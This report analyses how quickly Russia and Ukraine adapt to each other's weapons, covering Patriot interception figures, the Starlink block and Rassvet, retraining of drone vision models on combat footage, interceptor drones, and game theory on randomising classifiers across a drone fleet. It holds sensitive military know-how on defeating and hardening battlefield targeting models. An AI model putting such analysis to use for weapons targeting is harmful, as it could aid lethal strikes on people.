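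The overall rate can also fall without any change in the missiles. It is the product of two numbers:

overall interception rate = share of missiles aimed at covered places × interception rate at those places

If Patriot stops 60% of the missiles aimed at places it covers, an overall rate of 37% means that about 62% of the missiles went to covered places. If Russia cut that share to 10%, the overall rate would fall to 6%, with the same missiles and interceptors. Missile Matters reports that Russia was firing more ballistic missiles at targets near the front, where Ukraine rarely places Patriots. This shift also fits the steeper-dive explanation. RUSI uses a similar shift to support it, since a steep path reduces a missile's range and would suit nearby targets.

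A shortage of interceptors is a weaker explanation for a sudden fall. Ukraine once fired two or three interceptors at each missile and, by the autumn of 2025, was probably down to one. Suppose a single interceptor succeeds 65% of the time, which is in the range Missile Matters reports for the period before the drop. If misses are independent, at least one of two interceptors succeeds 1 − 0.35² = 88% of the time, so going from two to one would lower the success rate by about a quarter. Interceptors were also scarce in August, when results were good. The shortage may matter more over the long run. In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy complained of substantially fewer Patriot deliveries as attacks increased, according to WNYC's *U.K. will help Ukraine make long-range missiles by sharing classified tech information*.

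The attack-by-attack data casts doubt on the collapse itself. RUSI used a dataset that the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk compiled:

| Period in 2025 | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1–24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

On this count, Ukraine's interception rate in October was 18%, about three times the reported 6%, which must come from a different tally or month. It was also slightly higher than in the first part of the year. The summer rate was unusually high, and a few good nights account for much of that. Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the 50 summer attacks, while six engagements produced 52 of the 67 interceptions. Without two of those six, in which Ukraine shot down 17 of 27 missiles and 8 of 8, the summer rate falls to 29%. October's rate is just as sensitive to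 individual attacks, and falls to 12% without the attack of 22 October.

RUSI finds a longer decline, starting around 2024, even in places known to have a Patriot. Coverage can't explain that decline, and a gradual Russian adaptation is a reasonable guess, perhaps together with the shortage. But nobody outside the two governments knows how many interceptors Ukraine fired or at which missiles. An analyst would need that information to calculate the interception rate per attempt and see whether it fell, so the drop from 37% to 6% shouldn't count as a measured adaptation time of two months.

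### Starlink and the wait for new hardware

A jammer crew can retune its equipment in an afternoon, but some responses require things an army doesn't have. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), Russian units began fitting Starlink satellite internet terminals to cheap Molniya drones in November 2025. By January the drones were hitting vehicles on a highway that Ukraine's army relied on, far behind the front. SpaceX, the American company that runs Starlink, blocked Russian users on 1 February 2026 at Ukraine's request.

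The weapon in this case was Russian, so Russia was the defender and Ukraine was the opponent. Ukraine took about three months to adapt, counting from the first Molniya drones. Counting from the first Starlink-equipped BM-35, a longer-range drone that appeared on 15 January, it took 17 days. The block disabled both drones, so a report can make the adaptation look faster by counting from the later one.

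How long Russia then took to find a replacement depends on what counts as one. Some substitutes were available immediately. Russian forces already had mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to each other, and within about two weeks a Ukrainian spokesperson in the south was seeing fewer strikes by small piloted drones and more by glide bombs. Russia needed its own satellites for a real equivalent. A Ukrainian drone brigade commander guessed in February that finding an alternative would take about six months, and the Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to need at least that long to recreate even some of the effects.

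Rassvet, the Russian satellite network, reached the battlefield later in the year. In October, Kirichenko (2026) described it as small and partly broken but already steering Russian drones (*As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying*). By early November, nine months after the block, Ukrainian military intelligence was saying that Russia used it for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*, Reuters). A week later, the same intelligence service said that none of the 30 satellites had reached its planned orbit (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia's Starlink rival falls short*). A full equivalent of Starlink could be years away, partly because Russia lacks ground terminals (Gutterman, *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground*).

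Building such a response from scratch would take much longer than nine months. Less than three weeks after the block, a Russian minister said that Rassvet launches would begin that quarter, so the programme was well under way before Russia lost Starlink. The other side can also lengthen the delay by targeting suppliers. Vivdych (2026) argues in *For years Ukraine could jam or switch off Russia's battlefield comms* that sanctions on the company behind Rassvet wouldn't stop the programme but could make each satellite slower and more expensive to build.

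Ukraine now has to respond. *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, by then a presidential adviser, had given Ukraine six months to develop jamming against Rassvet, and that this time was running out when Russia put the third batch into orbit.

The need for more hardware can also slow down the side doing the jamming. In 2023 strike drones mostly used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, according to Molloy, they were spread between roughly 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and there weren't enough jammers along the front to cover the whole range. Buying and distributing several jammers for every stretch of trench takes longer than retuning one.

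### From jammers to classifiers

Finding a countermeasure to a vision model probably takes longer than the jamming figures suggest. GPS signals are faint and their frequencies are public, so Russian engineers knew how to attack Excalibur before the first shell landed, and they already had jammers. A tank crew doesn't know whether a new vision model relies on the turret, the tracks or the shadow. But nets and branches are cheap and easy to try, so a crew could find a net that works within days by luck.

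Spreading the countermeasure is likely to take longer. A jammer affects every guided shell that passes through its beam, whereas a net protects only the vehicle underneath it. Suppose a net defeats a model completely and crews fit it to 5% of their vehicles each week. The adaptation time ends when crews fit the first net, but the model still finds half of its former targets after ten weeks. The side using the model could therefore have plenty of time to respond even if the measured adaptation time is short.

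Radar libraries may be the exception. If a radar already has a second mode, its operators can switch to it within seconds, and every radar of that type can do so on the same night. The munitions cases are a poor guide to this because they all involved jammers that somebody had to move into place.

The repair figures apply least to classifiers. The three months for a radio and the nine for Rassvet partly reflect the need for new equipment, while a defender can often correct a classifier by loading new weights onto the same drone. This works only if the sensor still picks up something that separates the target from its surroundings. In October 2025 Russian vehicles began to advance under thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones, a problem that retraining couldn't have fixed. Ukraine switched many of its drones to thermal cameras, and CEPA credits this for the decline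 in Russian gains from around 27 square miles a day at the start of December to four by the end of the month, though winter conditions and heavy Russian losses may also have contributed. The response took about two months. Adapting a drone vision model to the new cameras would also have required collecting and labelling thermal images.

For a vision model on strike drones, a first effective countermeasure is plausible within a few weeks, and a defender should plan for it. A collapse across the whole front within six weeks is much less likely, unless the opponent already has the nets in storage.

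## Retraining drone vision models on combat footage

Ukraine's drone software is the closest example of a vision model that its owner has to keep retraining as an opponent adapts. The software searches drone video for Russian vehicles, steers strike drones into them, and guides interceptors towards Russian attack drones. Ukraine has published a good deal about how much data it collects, but almost nothing about how often it retrains the models or how much each new version improves.

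### Locking on and searching

In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes two common ways drones use these models. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. In the other, the drone flies to an assigned area and looks for a target itself.

A drone that finds its own targets depends on retraining much more than one that follows a target chosen by an operator. Once an operator has identified an object as a tank, the software mostly has to keep tracking the same shape. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, says this phase covers the last several hundred metres. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 400 metres in 20 seconds, so the software doesn't have to track the target for long. Trees might interrupt the tracking, but a camouflage net that would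 fool a classifier may make little difference if the operator has already recognised the target under it.

Litnarovych also cites a figure from the military broadcaster Forces News that AI-assisted targeting makes inexperienced operators up to four times as effective. Much of that gain probably comes from resisting jamming, because a drone that steers itself doesn't need its radio link in the final seconds, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the models recognise vehicles. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, thousands of drones were already flying themselves into targets by late 2024, but there is no public count of how many also select their own targets.

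### Millions of hours and 5 million frames

Ukraine has plenty of raw video. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers footage from more than 15,000 drone crews, had accumulated over two million hours, or about 228 years, by December 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's 228 years of combat footage powers next-generation AI drones* (2024). Litnarovych quotes an analyst who says Ukraine collected 228 years of video in 2024 alone, but this looks like the same total assigned to a single year.

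American developers have a large collection too. *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (Hale, 2026) reports that the U.S. company Enabled Intelligence announced in June 2026 that it would use 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage. According to RBC-Ukraine, the footage has gone through preliminary labelling and checks, and UNITED24 Media reports that approved users in Ukraine, the United States and allied NATO countries can get access. This should help developers train a model that recognises Russian equipment in general. But unless the company keeps adding recent video, the collection won't show a cover that Russian crews start using next month.

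Hours of video are a poor measure of training data, because somebody has to find and mark the vehicles in the footage. Avengers, the defence ministry's detection system, draws on about 5 million annotated frames, which would last 56 hours at 25 frames per second. The frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, so they cover far more fighting than 56 hours of continuous video would, but they are still a tiny fraction of what the drones record.

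At 30 seconds per frame, labelling 5 million frames would take about 42,000 hours, or roughly 20 years for one full-time worker. Labelling frames to retrain a model against a single countermeasure would take far less time. At the same speed, five people could label 5,000 frames of netted tanks in just over eight hours.

Finding those 5,000 frames may be the harder job. A deputy defence minister said that thousands of videos were reaching the dataset every day and that a dedicated team was labelling them continuously (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, 2025). But if the team uses the current model to choose which videos to label, it will tend to skip footage of vehicles that the model can't detect.

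Most of the Avengers data comes from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, which also records more than 6,600 hits on Russian targets a day. When a human pilot finds and hits a vehicle that the model failed to flag, the strike record shows the miss and provides the correct label. The ministry hasn't said whether it uses the records this way.

### Training inside Avengers Labs

The ministry lets companies train models on this data through the Avengers Labs platform without handing the data over. Developers send in their training and validation code, and the training runs on the ministry's side, an official explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. The data comes from both infrared sensors and daylight cameras, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Thermal images matter because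 fog can blind a daylight camera, as Ukrainian drone units found in October 2025.

The Ukrainian government adopted rules for access to the Avengers Labs platform in March 2026. By late September, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using it and three developments tested there were in use on the battlefield, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. The same announcement opened the platform to up to 12 British companies. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Britain was still inviting proposals at that point, so the platform may not have produced any British drone models yet. The first British trial under the wider agreement uses buried fibre-optic cables to detect intruders at military bases. In November, Denmark signed a letter of intent that includes access to the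 platform, according to Singsit (2026) in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*.

More developers should mean more attempts at any given problem, but the data protections slow them down. Livingstone reports that the ministry anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. The length of the delay isn't public. If it were four weeks, an outside company would have to wait that long to start training against a new type of net, while the ministry's own team could presumably start at once. Developers who can't handle the footage directly may also struggle to work out why their model fails.

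A good reason to accept these drawbacks is that Russian engineers with a copy of the dataset could train a similar model and test covers on it before fitting them to any tank. That would shorten Russia's adaptation time, perhaps by more than the release delay adds to Ukraine's update latency.

The last steps, from a trained model to a drone in the air, are the least documented. Avengers runs inside DELTA's video module, so the ministry can probably update it centrally for every unit. A model that runs on the drone itself has to be installed on each drone, but units use up most of these drones quickly. If a factory starts installing a new model today and units hold three weeks of stock, the old model will be gone in about three weeks even if no crew loads an update.

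### The same 70% in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said that Avengers could identify 70% of Russian vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single item in 2.2 seconds (*Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*). In August 2026 the ministry again reported 70%, but for "all enemy targets". Over the same period, the number of video streams grew from more than 50,000 a month to more than 100,000.

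The press office may have reused the old number without anyone measuring the rate again, or the model may have improved while Russian crews got better at hiding. If the 2026 figure includes infantry, who are harder to spot than tanks, then an unchanged 70% would be progress. The published figures fit all of these explanations, so they can't show whether retraining has kept up with Russian countermeasures.

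The ministry also has not explained how it calculated the 70% detection rate. Calculating a detection rate requires counting the targets the model missed, which is easy on a labelled test set but hard on live video. There is no published false-alarm rate either, so the model could be detecting 70% of targets while also raising many false alarms.

By late 2024 Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of equipment a week. These live counts can't show whether retraining is keeping up with the opponent's adaptation, because a drop could result from either better camouflage nets or fewer vehicles on the move.

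The software needs 2.2 seconds to find an object. That figure doesn't indicate how long the ministry needs to correct the software after a countermeasure appears.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* is the closest thing to an official statement on retraining frequency. It mentions continued training on new data and better detection of tanks camouflaged in forests, but gives no retraining interval or before-and-after scores. Data is added to the dataset daily, but a new model could follow every week or every six months. The ministry also declined to give Reuters any information about Avengers. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since scores for each type of camouflage would show Russian crews which one to use.

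### What Russia changed

It is hard to tell which Russian camouflage is a response to vision models. UNITED24 Media lists detecting camouflaged equipment and personnel among the jobs that AI systems already do at the front, so Russian forces are clearly hiding from drones. But human pilots watch the same video, and crews had reason to hide from them before drones used vision models. It is therefore unclear when nets over tanks became a countermeasure to classifiers. The same is true of the decoys and mock missiles on Shahed-type drones, which can fool a radar operator or an interceptor pilot as easily as software.

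The clearest example of an opponent adapting to machine vision involves Merops, an interceptor drone from a company founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. A pilot guides it to within sight of a Shahed, and it then attacks on its own. According to *Automated shootdown*, it approached from below, where the target stands out against the sky. Once Russian operators realised this, they began flying the Shaheds lower. DroneXL (2026) adds that the Shaheds later began making random evasive manoeuvres every few minutes to defeat the targeting algorithms.

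A Shahed that flies lower leaves an interceptor less room to get underneath it. If the interceptor attacks from the side or above, the Shahed appears in its camera against fields and roofs, and a model trained mostly on dark shapes against the sky would probably do worse. Retraining on such images could recover part of the loss. The countermeasure also has a drawback for Russia, because a low drone is an easier target for the machine guns that many Ukrainian crews still use.

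The random turns make a Shahed's position harder to predict, which is a problem for the tracking and steering software, but they don't change what the drone looks like. It isn't obvious that they disrupt the final attack much. If a drone turns every three minutes and the autonomous phase lasts 20 seconds, only about one attack in nine will coincide with a turn. The turns may do more to disrupt the earlier phase, when the pilot is still trying to bring the interceptor within sight.

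Neither change has a published date. Janes (2025) quotes a NATO official who said in November 2025 that Ukraine had been using Merops for over a year and a half, and DroneXL described both Russian responses in March 2026, so Russia's first adaptation could have taken anywhere from a few weeks to almost two years. DroneXL says the operators adapted "quickly", while *Automated shootdown* says more generally that Russia reworks its drones and tactics every few months.

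DroneXL also gives Merops a "confirmed" hit rate of 95%, without saying who confirmed it or when. A rate measured before the Shaheds' flight patterns changed would show how well the system worked against an opponent who hadn't adapted, while one measured afterwards would mean the countermeasures barely worked.

### Jet engines and the limits of retraining

Vivdych (2026) argues in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that Russia's bigger response to cheap interceptors was faster drones. Jet-powered Shaheds reach up to 500 km/h, and a Ukrainian air force commander estimated in April 2026 that they made up 15–20% of launches (Bryan-Low, *As Russia deploys jet-powered Shaheds, companies turn to faster interceptor drones*, 2026). The fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reached 300 to 400 km/h as of October, according to an Associated Press report (ABC News, *Drones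 outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors*, 2026).

Jet-powered drones are harder to catch, which retraining can't fix, and also harder for vision software to recognise in time. An interceptor that can't catch a drone from behind has to meet it from the front or the side. If the two approach head-on at 370 and 500 km/h, they close at about 240 metres per second. A camera that first picks out the drone at 500 metres leaves the software about two seconds to recognise it and steer. A bigger, more accurate model could make things worse if it is slower. Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor, told Business Insider that more complex software adds lag.

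In the Associated Press report, the commander of an air-defence unit complained that his crew couldn't get "a proper lock" on the jets. His crew relied on heavy machine guns, so he wasn't describing a failure of machine vision.

### How quickly interceptor makers respond

Manufacturers have practical reasons to automate interceptors. Kasapoğlu reports in *Ukraine's Drone War* that Russia launched more than 8,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys in May 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. SkyFall can build 50,000 interceptors a month, but its head of autonomy told DroneXL (2026) that there aren't enough skilled pilots to fly them.

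Most upgrades with published timing are largely airframe changes. Bryan-Low reports on SkyFall's faster P1-SUN, and *Ukraine's Vluchnyk Zorelit v4 interceptor update includes speed, range, and payload* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes a similar change to another drone. Unmanned Airspace reports on a new Sting that combines a faster airframe with new software. The best example of an interceptor in which software does most of the final steering is the Zirka, covered in *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* (Zoria, 2026).

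| Interceptor | What changed | Kind of change | Published timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1-SUN Jetkiller | Top speed up from 310 to 370 km/h | Airframe | About 3 months from the start of work to battlefield tests | Bryan-Low |
| Zorelit v4 | Speed, range and payload | Airframe | Announced February 2026, no start date | Rozouvan |
| Sting 2.0 | Higher speed and automatic detection, with guidance to follow | Airframe and software | Work began in early 2026 | Unmanned Airspace |
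| Zirka | Software detects, tracks and steers towards the target | Software, perhaps with other changes | Jet drone shot down by November 2026, no start date | Zoria |

The makers' success figures are hard to use. SkyFall says the regular P1-SUN hit more than 5,500 Shaheds between November 2025 and July 2026, a figure Reuters couldn't verify. Wild Hornets gave more than 3,000 for the Sting by March 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the Ukrainian interceptor drones wanted around the Gulf* (2026). Neither company says how many interceptors it took, so the counts could rise just because factories built more drones. The Sting's total also isn't evidence for machine vision, because as late as May 2026 DroneXL was describing its interceptions as fully manual, with the pilot flying the drone into the Shahed and setting off the charge.

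Alta Ares, a Franco-Ukrainian company, gives a 54% success rate for its AI interceptors, according to UNITED24 Media. A rate is more informative than a count of successes, but the number of attempts is missing. The 95% that MaXon Systems advertises is, according to UNITED24 Media, the share of the interception process that its system automates, so it doesn't measure how often the system hits its targets.

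The best evidence of results covers Ukraine's air defence as a whole. Muchitsch (2026) reports in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* that it was stopping 50–60% of jet-powered drones in the summer of 2026 and 77.4% by early December, by the General Staff's count. Guns, missiles and jamming may have contributed to the improvement, so the share due to better vision software is unknown.

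Ukrainian drone makers have a reputation for updating software within days. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* claims only that an idea can reach real-world testing within weeks. No interceptor maker seems to have published a dated case in which it gathered new footage, retrained a vision model and got it to crews within days. A small team could plausibly deliver a simple change that quickly, such as a lower detection threshold. But a model that has to recognise a new kind of drone from the front, at night, needs footage that may take weeks to collect.

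Problems unrelated to engineering can delay even a finished product. The Octopus interceptor was technically ready for mass production at the start of 2025, and factories had capacity from February. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* reports that an intellectual property dispute inside the Ukrainian government then delayed production until the autumn, through a summer of severe Shahed attacks.

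## Who moves last when the two sides update at different rates

Suppose a strike drone's classifier can rely on either a vehicle's heat or its shape, and the vehicle's crew can fake only one of them. An insulating cover changes the heat, and a wooden frame changes the shape. Assume for illustration that the classifier detects 20% of vehicles if the crew has faked the cue it relies on, and 80% otherwise.

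| | Crew fakes heat | Crew fakes shape |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on heat | 20% | 80% |
| Classifier relies on shape | 80% | 20% |

The side that chooses second, knowing the other's choice, wins. If the crew learns that the classifier relies on heat, the crew fakes heat and the detection rate drops to 20%. If the defender knows the crew has already built wooden frames, the defender relies on heat and the detection rate is 80%.

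Game theorists call the side that commits first the leader and the other side the follower. The follower's best response is the choice that gives it the best result against the leader's choice. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes the choice that gives it the best result, given that the follower will choose its best response. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, adds two conditions: the leader can't back out, and the follower sees the leader's commitment before acting. A fielded model meets these conditions only roughly. The defender can replace it once the next update is ready, and the opposing crews have to infer what it relies on from which vehicles survive.

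Moving first can be an advantage. In one of Conitzer's examples, a player earns 1 if both sides choose at once and 2 by committing first, because the commitment changes what the other player wants to do. Committing first can't produce that kind of gain with heat and shape, because the game is zero-sum, since every extra vehicle the defender detects is one the crew wanted to hide.

### A secret random choice

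The defender can avoid the leader's 20% by choosing at random and hiding the result. If it relies on heat with probability *p*, the detection rate is:

- 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) if the crew fakes heat
- 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) if the crew fakes shape

At *p* = 0.5 both expressions equal 50%, so the crew gains nothing by choosing one cue over the other. At any other value, one of the choices lowers detection below 50%. For example, at *p* = 0.7, faking heat lowers it to 38%. The crew can do the same calculation and hold detection to 50% by choosing at random which cue to fake.

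John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, the best average result one side can guarantee by randomising equals the result the other side can hold it to, so the order of play doesn't matter. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that the Stackelberg solution for such games agrees with the Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's.

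The defender could announce its 50/50 odds, as long as it hides the result of each draw. Conitzer points out that a leader gains nothing by drawing at random if the follower sees the result before acting. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a setting where the learner reveals the model it has drawn and each person then adjusts to it. In the heat-and-shape example, revealing the draw would bring detection back down to 20%.

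Security agencies already randomise in this way. Korzhyk and colleagues describe software that schedules police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and a similar system that assigns air marshals to flights. They worry that the defender may not know how much an attacker can observe. In a large class of these games, the same random strategy is right whether or not the attacker has observed it, but this may not hold when the attacker can hit several targets at once.

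Dritsoula and colleagues count false alarms against the defender and still find that it must randomise, but only among simple rules that set a threshold on how much the attacker stands to gain.

### Different models across a fleet

A defender could put the heat model on a randomly chosen half of its drones and the shape model on the rest. A crew that hears a drone coming wouldn't know which model it carries, so detection would be 50% whichever cue the crew faked. It would stay at 50% even if the opponent captured drones, copied both models and worked out the ratio. But the drones would have to look alike from outside, and the defender would have to mix them within each unit, because crews facing a brigade that flew only heat models would soon notice.

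A single model's detection rate is 80% while it works and 20% while a countermeasure defeats it, so it beats the mixed fleet only if it is effective more than half the time. The earlier model worked for 30 days before crews defeated it with nets, then stayed defeated for 50. With these detection rates, it would average 42.5% over the 80 days, which is less than the mixed fleet achieves without any retraining.

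This only works if the two models have different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove exactly when a random choice between two classifiers helps. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two models' miss rates when the opponent picks the best countermeasure against each. Let *q* be the share of targets for which some countermeasure fools each model but no single one fools both. Mixing helps only if *q* is larger than the difference between *m*₁ and *m*₂. A 50/50 mix is then best, and its miss rate is:

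½(*m*₁ + *m*₂ − *q*)

In the heat-or-shape game, both miss rates are 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, so the mixed fleet's miss rate is 0.5. If the opponent finds a net that hides both heat and shape on half of the vehicles that make up *q*, then *q* falls to 0.3 and the fleet's miss rate rises to 0.65. If one model is much weaker than the other, the defender should use the better one on every drone.

Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that *q* is hard to make large in practice, because changes that fool one network often fool another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier sees it. Images altered to defeat one purifier also defeated systems with other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, and the paper concludes that switching randomly among similar defences may fail. The alterations were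 tiny pixel changes, and every system used the same classifier behind its purifier, so the 80.4% figure doesn't apply to nets on tanks. Still, two vision models trained on the same footage in the same way probably share many weaknesses, so a thermal model and a daylight model would be a safer pair.

### The slower side leads

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their data to get a better result, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. Earlier research assumed that these people adapt instantly, which always makes the classifier's owner the leader. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn gradually and found that the slower side leads.

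Their spam example shows why. Suppose a company retrains its filter every couple of hours and spammers rewrite their emails once a week. A spammer's success over the week hardly depends on the filter that was running on Monday morning, because the company will have replaced it by lunchtime. The spammer does best by choosing the email that will get the most clicks after the filter has reacted, which makes the spammer the leader. If the company keeps its filter for months, spammers have time to find what beats it, and the company has to plan for their response.

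In their model, θ stands for the classifier's settings and μ for the opponent's overall countermeasure. The defender has an average loss *L*(μ, θ) and the opponent has its own, *R*(μ, θ), and each side wants its own loss to be low. The best responses are:

- for the defender, the θ that minimises *L*(μ, θ) for a given μ
- for the opponent, the μ that minimises *R*(μ, θ) for a given θ

The side that leads plans for the other side's best response. If the defender leads, it picks the θ with the lowest *L* after that response, and if the opponent leads, it picks the μ with the lowest *R*.

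Each epoch consists of one update by the slower side, followed by τ updates by the faster side. If τ is large, the faster side has almost reached its best response by the time the slower side updates again.

When the defender is slower, it can't calculate in advance how the opponent will react, so it fields a slightly altered model, lets the opponent adapt, measures its own loss and adjusts. Zrnic and colleagues prove that the defender's average loss approaches the best it could achieve as leader. Over *T* epochs, its total loss exceeds that best by at most a constant times √*d* × *T*^(3/4), where *d* is the number of settings in the model. The bound on the average excess shrinks like *T*^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many epochs.

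When the defender is faster, it reaches its best response within each epoch. Over many epochs, the opponent learns which countermeasure works best once the defender has reacted. As τ and then *T* grow, both sides' average losses approach what they would be if the opponent led. A defender that can choose its update rate can therefore choose whether to lead or follow.

In a zero-sum game following is never worse, because:

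max over μ of [min over θ of *L*(μ, θ)] ≤ min over θ of [max over μ of *L*(μ, θ)]

The left side is the defender's loss when it follows, and the right side is its loss when it leads. For any countermeasure μ′ and any model θ′, the lowest loss the defender can get against μ′ is at most *L*(μ′, θ′), which is at most the highest loss the opponent can inflict on θ′. This holds for every pair, including the one where μ′ and θ′ are each side's best choice as leader, which gives the inequality. With heat and shape, the defender's miss rate is 20% if it follows and 80% if it leads. The two sides are equal only if the game has a Nash equilibrium, and this one has none unless the players randomise.

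### When both sides prefer the same order

Strategic classification usually isn't zero-sum, and there the results are more surprising. Zrnic and colleagues work through a linear regression in which the defender estimates an outcome by multiplying a measured feature by a weight θ. The opponent can shift the feature by up to a budget *B* and wants the estimate to be high. With one feature and a true coefficient of 1, the defender's loss apart from noise is:

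½(1 − θ)² + ½μ²θ²

The first term is the loss from giving a useful feature too little weight, and the second is the error from the shift μ. The opponent gains μθ. Suppose the budget is 2.

If the defender moves first, the opponent uses its whole budget whatever positive weight θ the defender picks. The defender's loss is then ½(1 − θ)² + 2θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.2. If the opponent moves first, it knows that the defender will respond to a shift of μ with a weight of 1/(1 + μ²). The opponent's gain is then μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest at μ = 1.

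| | Weight θ | Shift μ | Defender's loss | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender leads | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Opponent leads | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both sides do better when the opponent moves first. The opponent then holds back half of its budget, because a bigger shift would make the defender trust the feature less. This lets the defender give a useful feature more weight. With a budget of 1 or less, the order makes no difference because the opponent has no reason to hold back.

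This is possible because the opponent wants a high estimate and does not benefit from the defender's errors in themselves. With heat and shape, however, the detection rate and the escape rate add up to 100% in every cell of the table, so a change in the order of play can only help one side at the other's expense.

War isn't perfectly zero-sum either. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) points out that attackers and defenders each bear losses that don't benefit the other. A net that slows a tank hurts its crew more than it helps the defender, so both sides might be better off if the crew used lighter nets and the defender retrained less often. But the main question is whether the drone finds the tank, and on that the two sides want opposite things, so the zero-sum result, which favours moving last, is probably the better guide.

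Zrnic and colleagues also prove that in a version of logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification, neither side is worse off when the opponent leads. They then ran simulations of 50,000 epochs each on 100 artificial data points, in which only the negative cases could disguise themselves. The faster side made 200 updates per epoch in runs where the opponent had a fixed budget for changes, and 100 in runs where the opponent incurred a penalty for each change.

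With a budget of 2 and genuine positives making up 10% or 50% of the data, both sides did clearly better when the opponent led. At 90%, or with a budget of 1, losses were eventually the same whichever side led. Runs that penalised changes gave similar results, and the gap between the two orders shrank as the penalty grew. These simulations confirm the theory in cases built to match it, using artificial data and opponents that follow simple optimisation rules.

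### How well the assumptions fit a war

The first difficulty is the size of the speed gap. If an opponent changes its countermeasure once a month, 200 updates between changes would mean one every 3.6 hours. The U.S. Air Force's three-hour goal for the most dangerous threats is about that fast, but for drones in Ukraine, Bendett estimates two weeks to three months for both sides. The number of epochs is just as unrealistic, since 50,000 weekly epochs would take more than 950 years, although the losses might settle much sooner.

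Zrnic and colleagues have one result with a smaller gap between the two sides' update rates. If the opponent improves steadily and starts each epoch from where it left off, a slow defender's guarantee holds with a fixed number of opponent updates per epoch, which depends on the shape of the opponent's loss. For a bowl-shaped loss that is ten times as sharply curved in one direction as in another, their condition requires 22 or more updates per epoch. They give no matching result for a fast defender.

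The theorems don't cover comparable speeds, because neither side settles before the other moves. Suppose crews fit nets, and a month later most of their vehicles have survived. The nets may be a good choice even after the defender retrains, or the defender may not have retrained yet. A leader has to know which, and the crews can't tell. With heat and shape, every best response makes the other side's current choice wrong, so the two sides could keep switching forever. The average detection rate would then depend on release schedules and delays.

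The defender also has to know the opponent's pace. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the opponent adapts on a fixed timescale, which the defender can estimate from how quickly its data shift. That is reasonable for a big internet company, but published adaptation times from Ukraine range from days to months, and an army can choose to speed up or slow down. Zrnic and colleagues recognise that if both sides could choose their pace, they would first compete over who leads. If both wanted to lead, both would slow down, perhaps until they stopped interacting. In a zero-sum war both would rather follow, so both have a reason to speed up. If they succeed equally, their speeds will be comparable and the theorems will no longer apply.

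A slow defender in the model also measures its own loss in every epoch, which the owner of a strike-drone classifier often can't do.

The proofs also need smooth losses, so that a small change in either side's choice has only a small effect. Some countermeasures, such as a gradual drift in a radar's frequency, meet this condition. Using a net does not, because a crew either has one or doesn't. The main result for a slow defender also requires a loss with a simple bowl shape, which a neural network's loss doesn't have. For less regular losses, Zrnic and colleagues show only that a slow defender approaches a point where small adjustments stop helping, which may be far from the best model overall.

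Finally, the game has to stay the same, with both loss functions and the underlying data fixed. In Ukraine, Russia introduced jet-powered Shaheds and Ukraine moved many of its drones to thermal cameras within months. Each of these changed the game, so lessons from earlier epochs may no longer hold.

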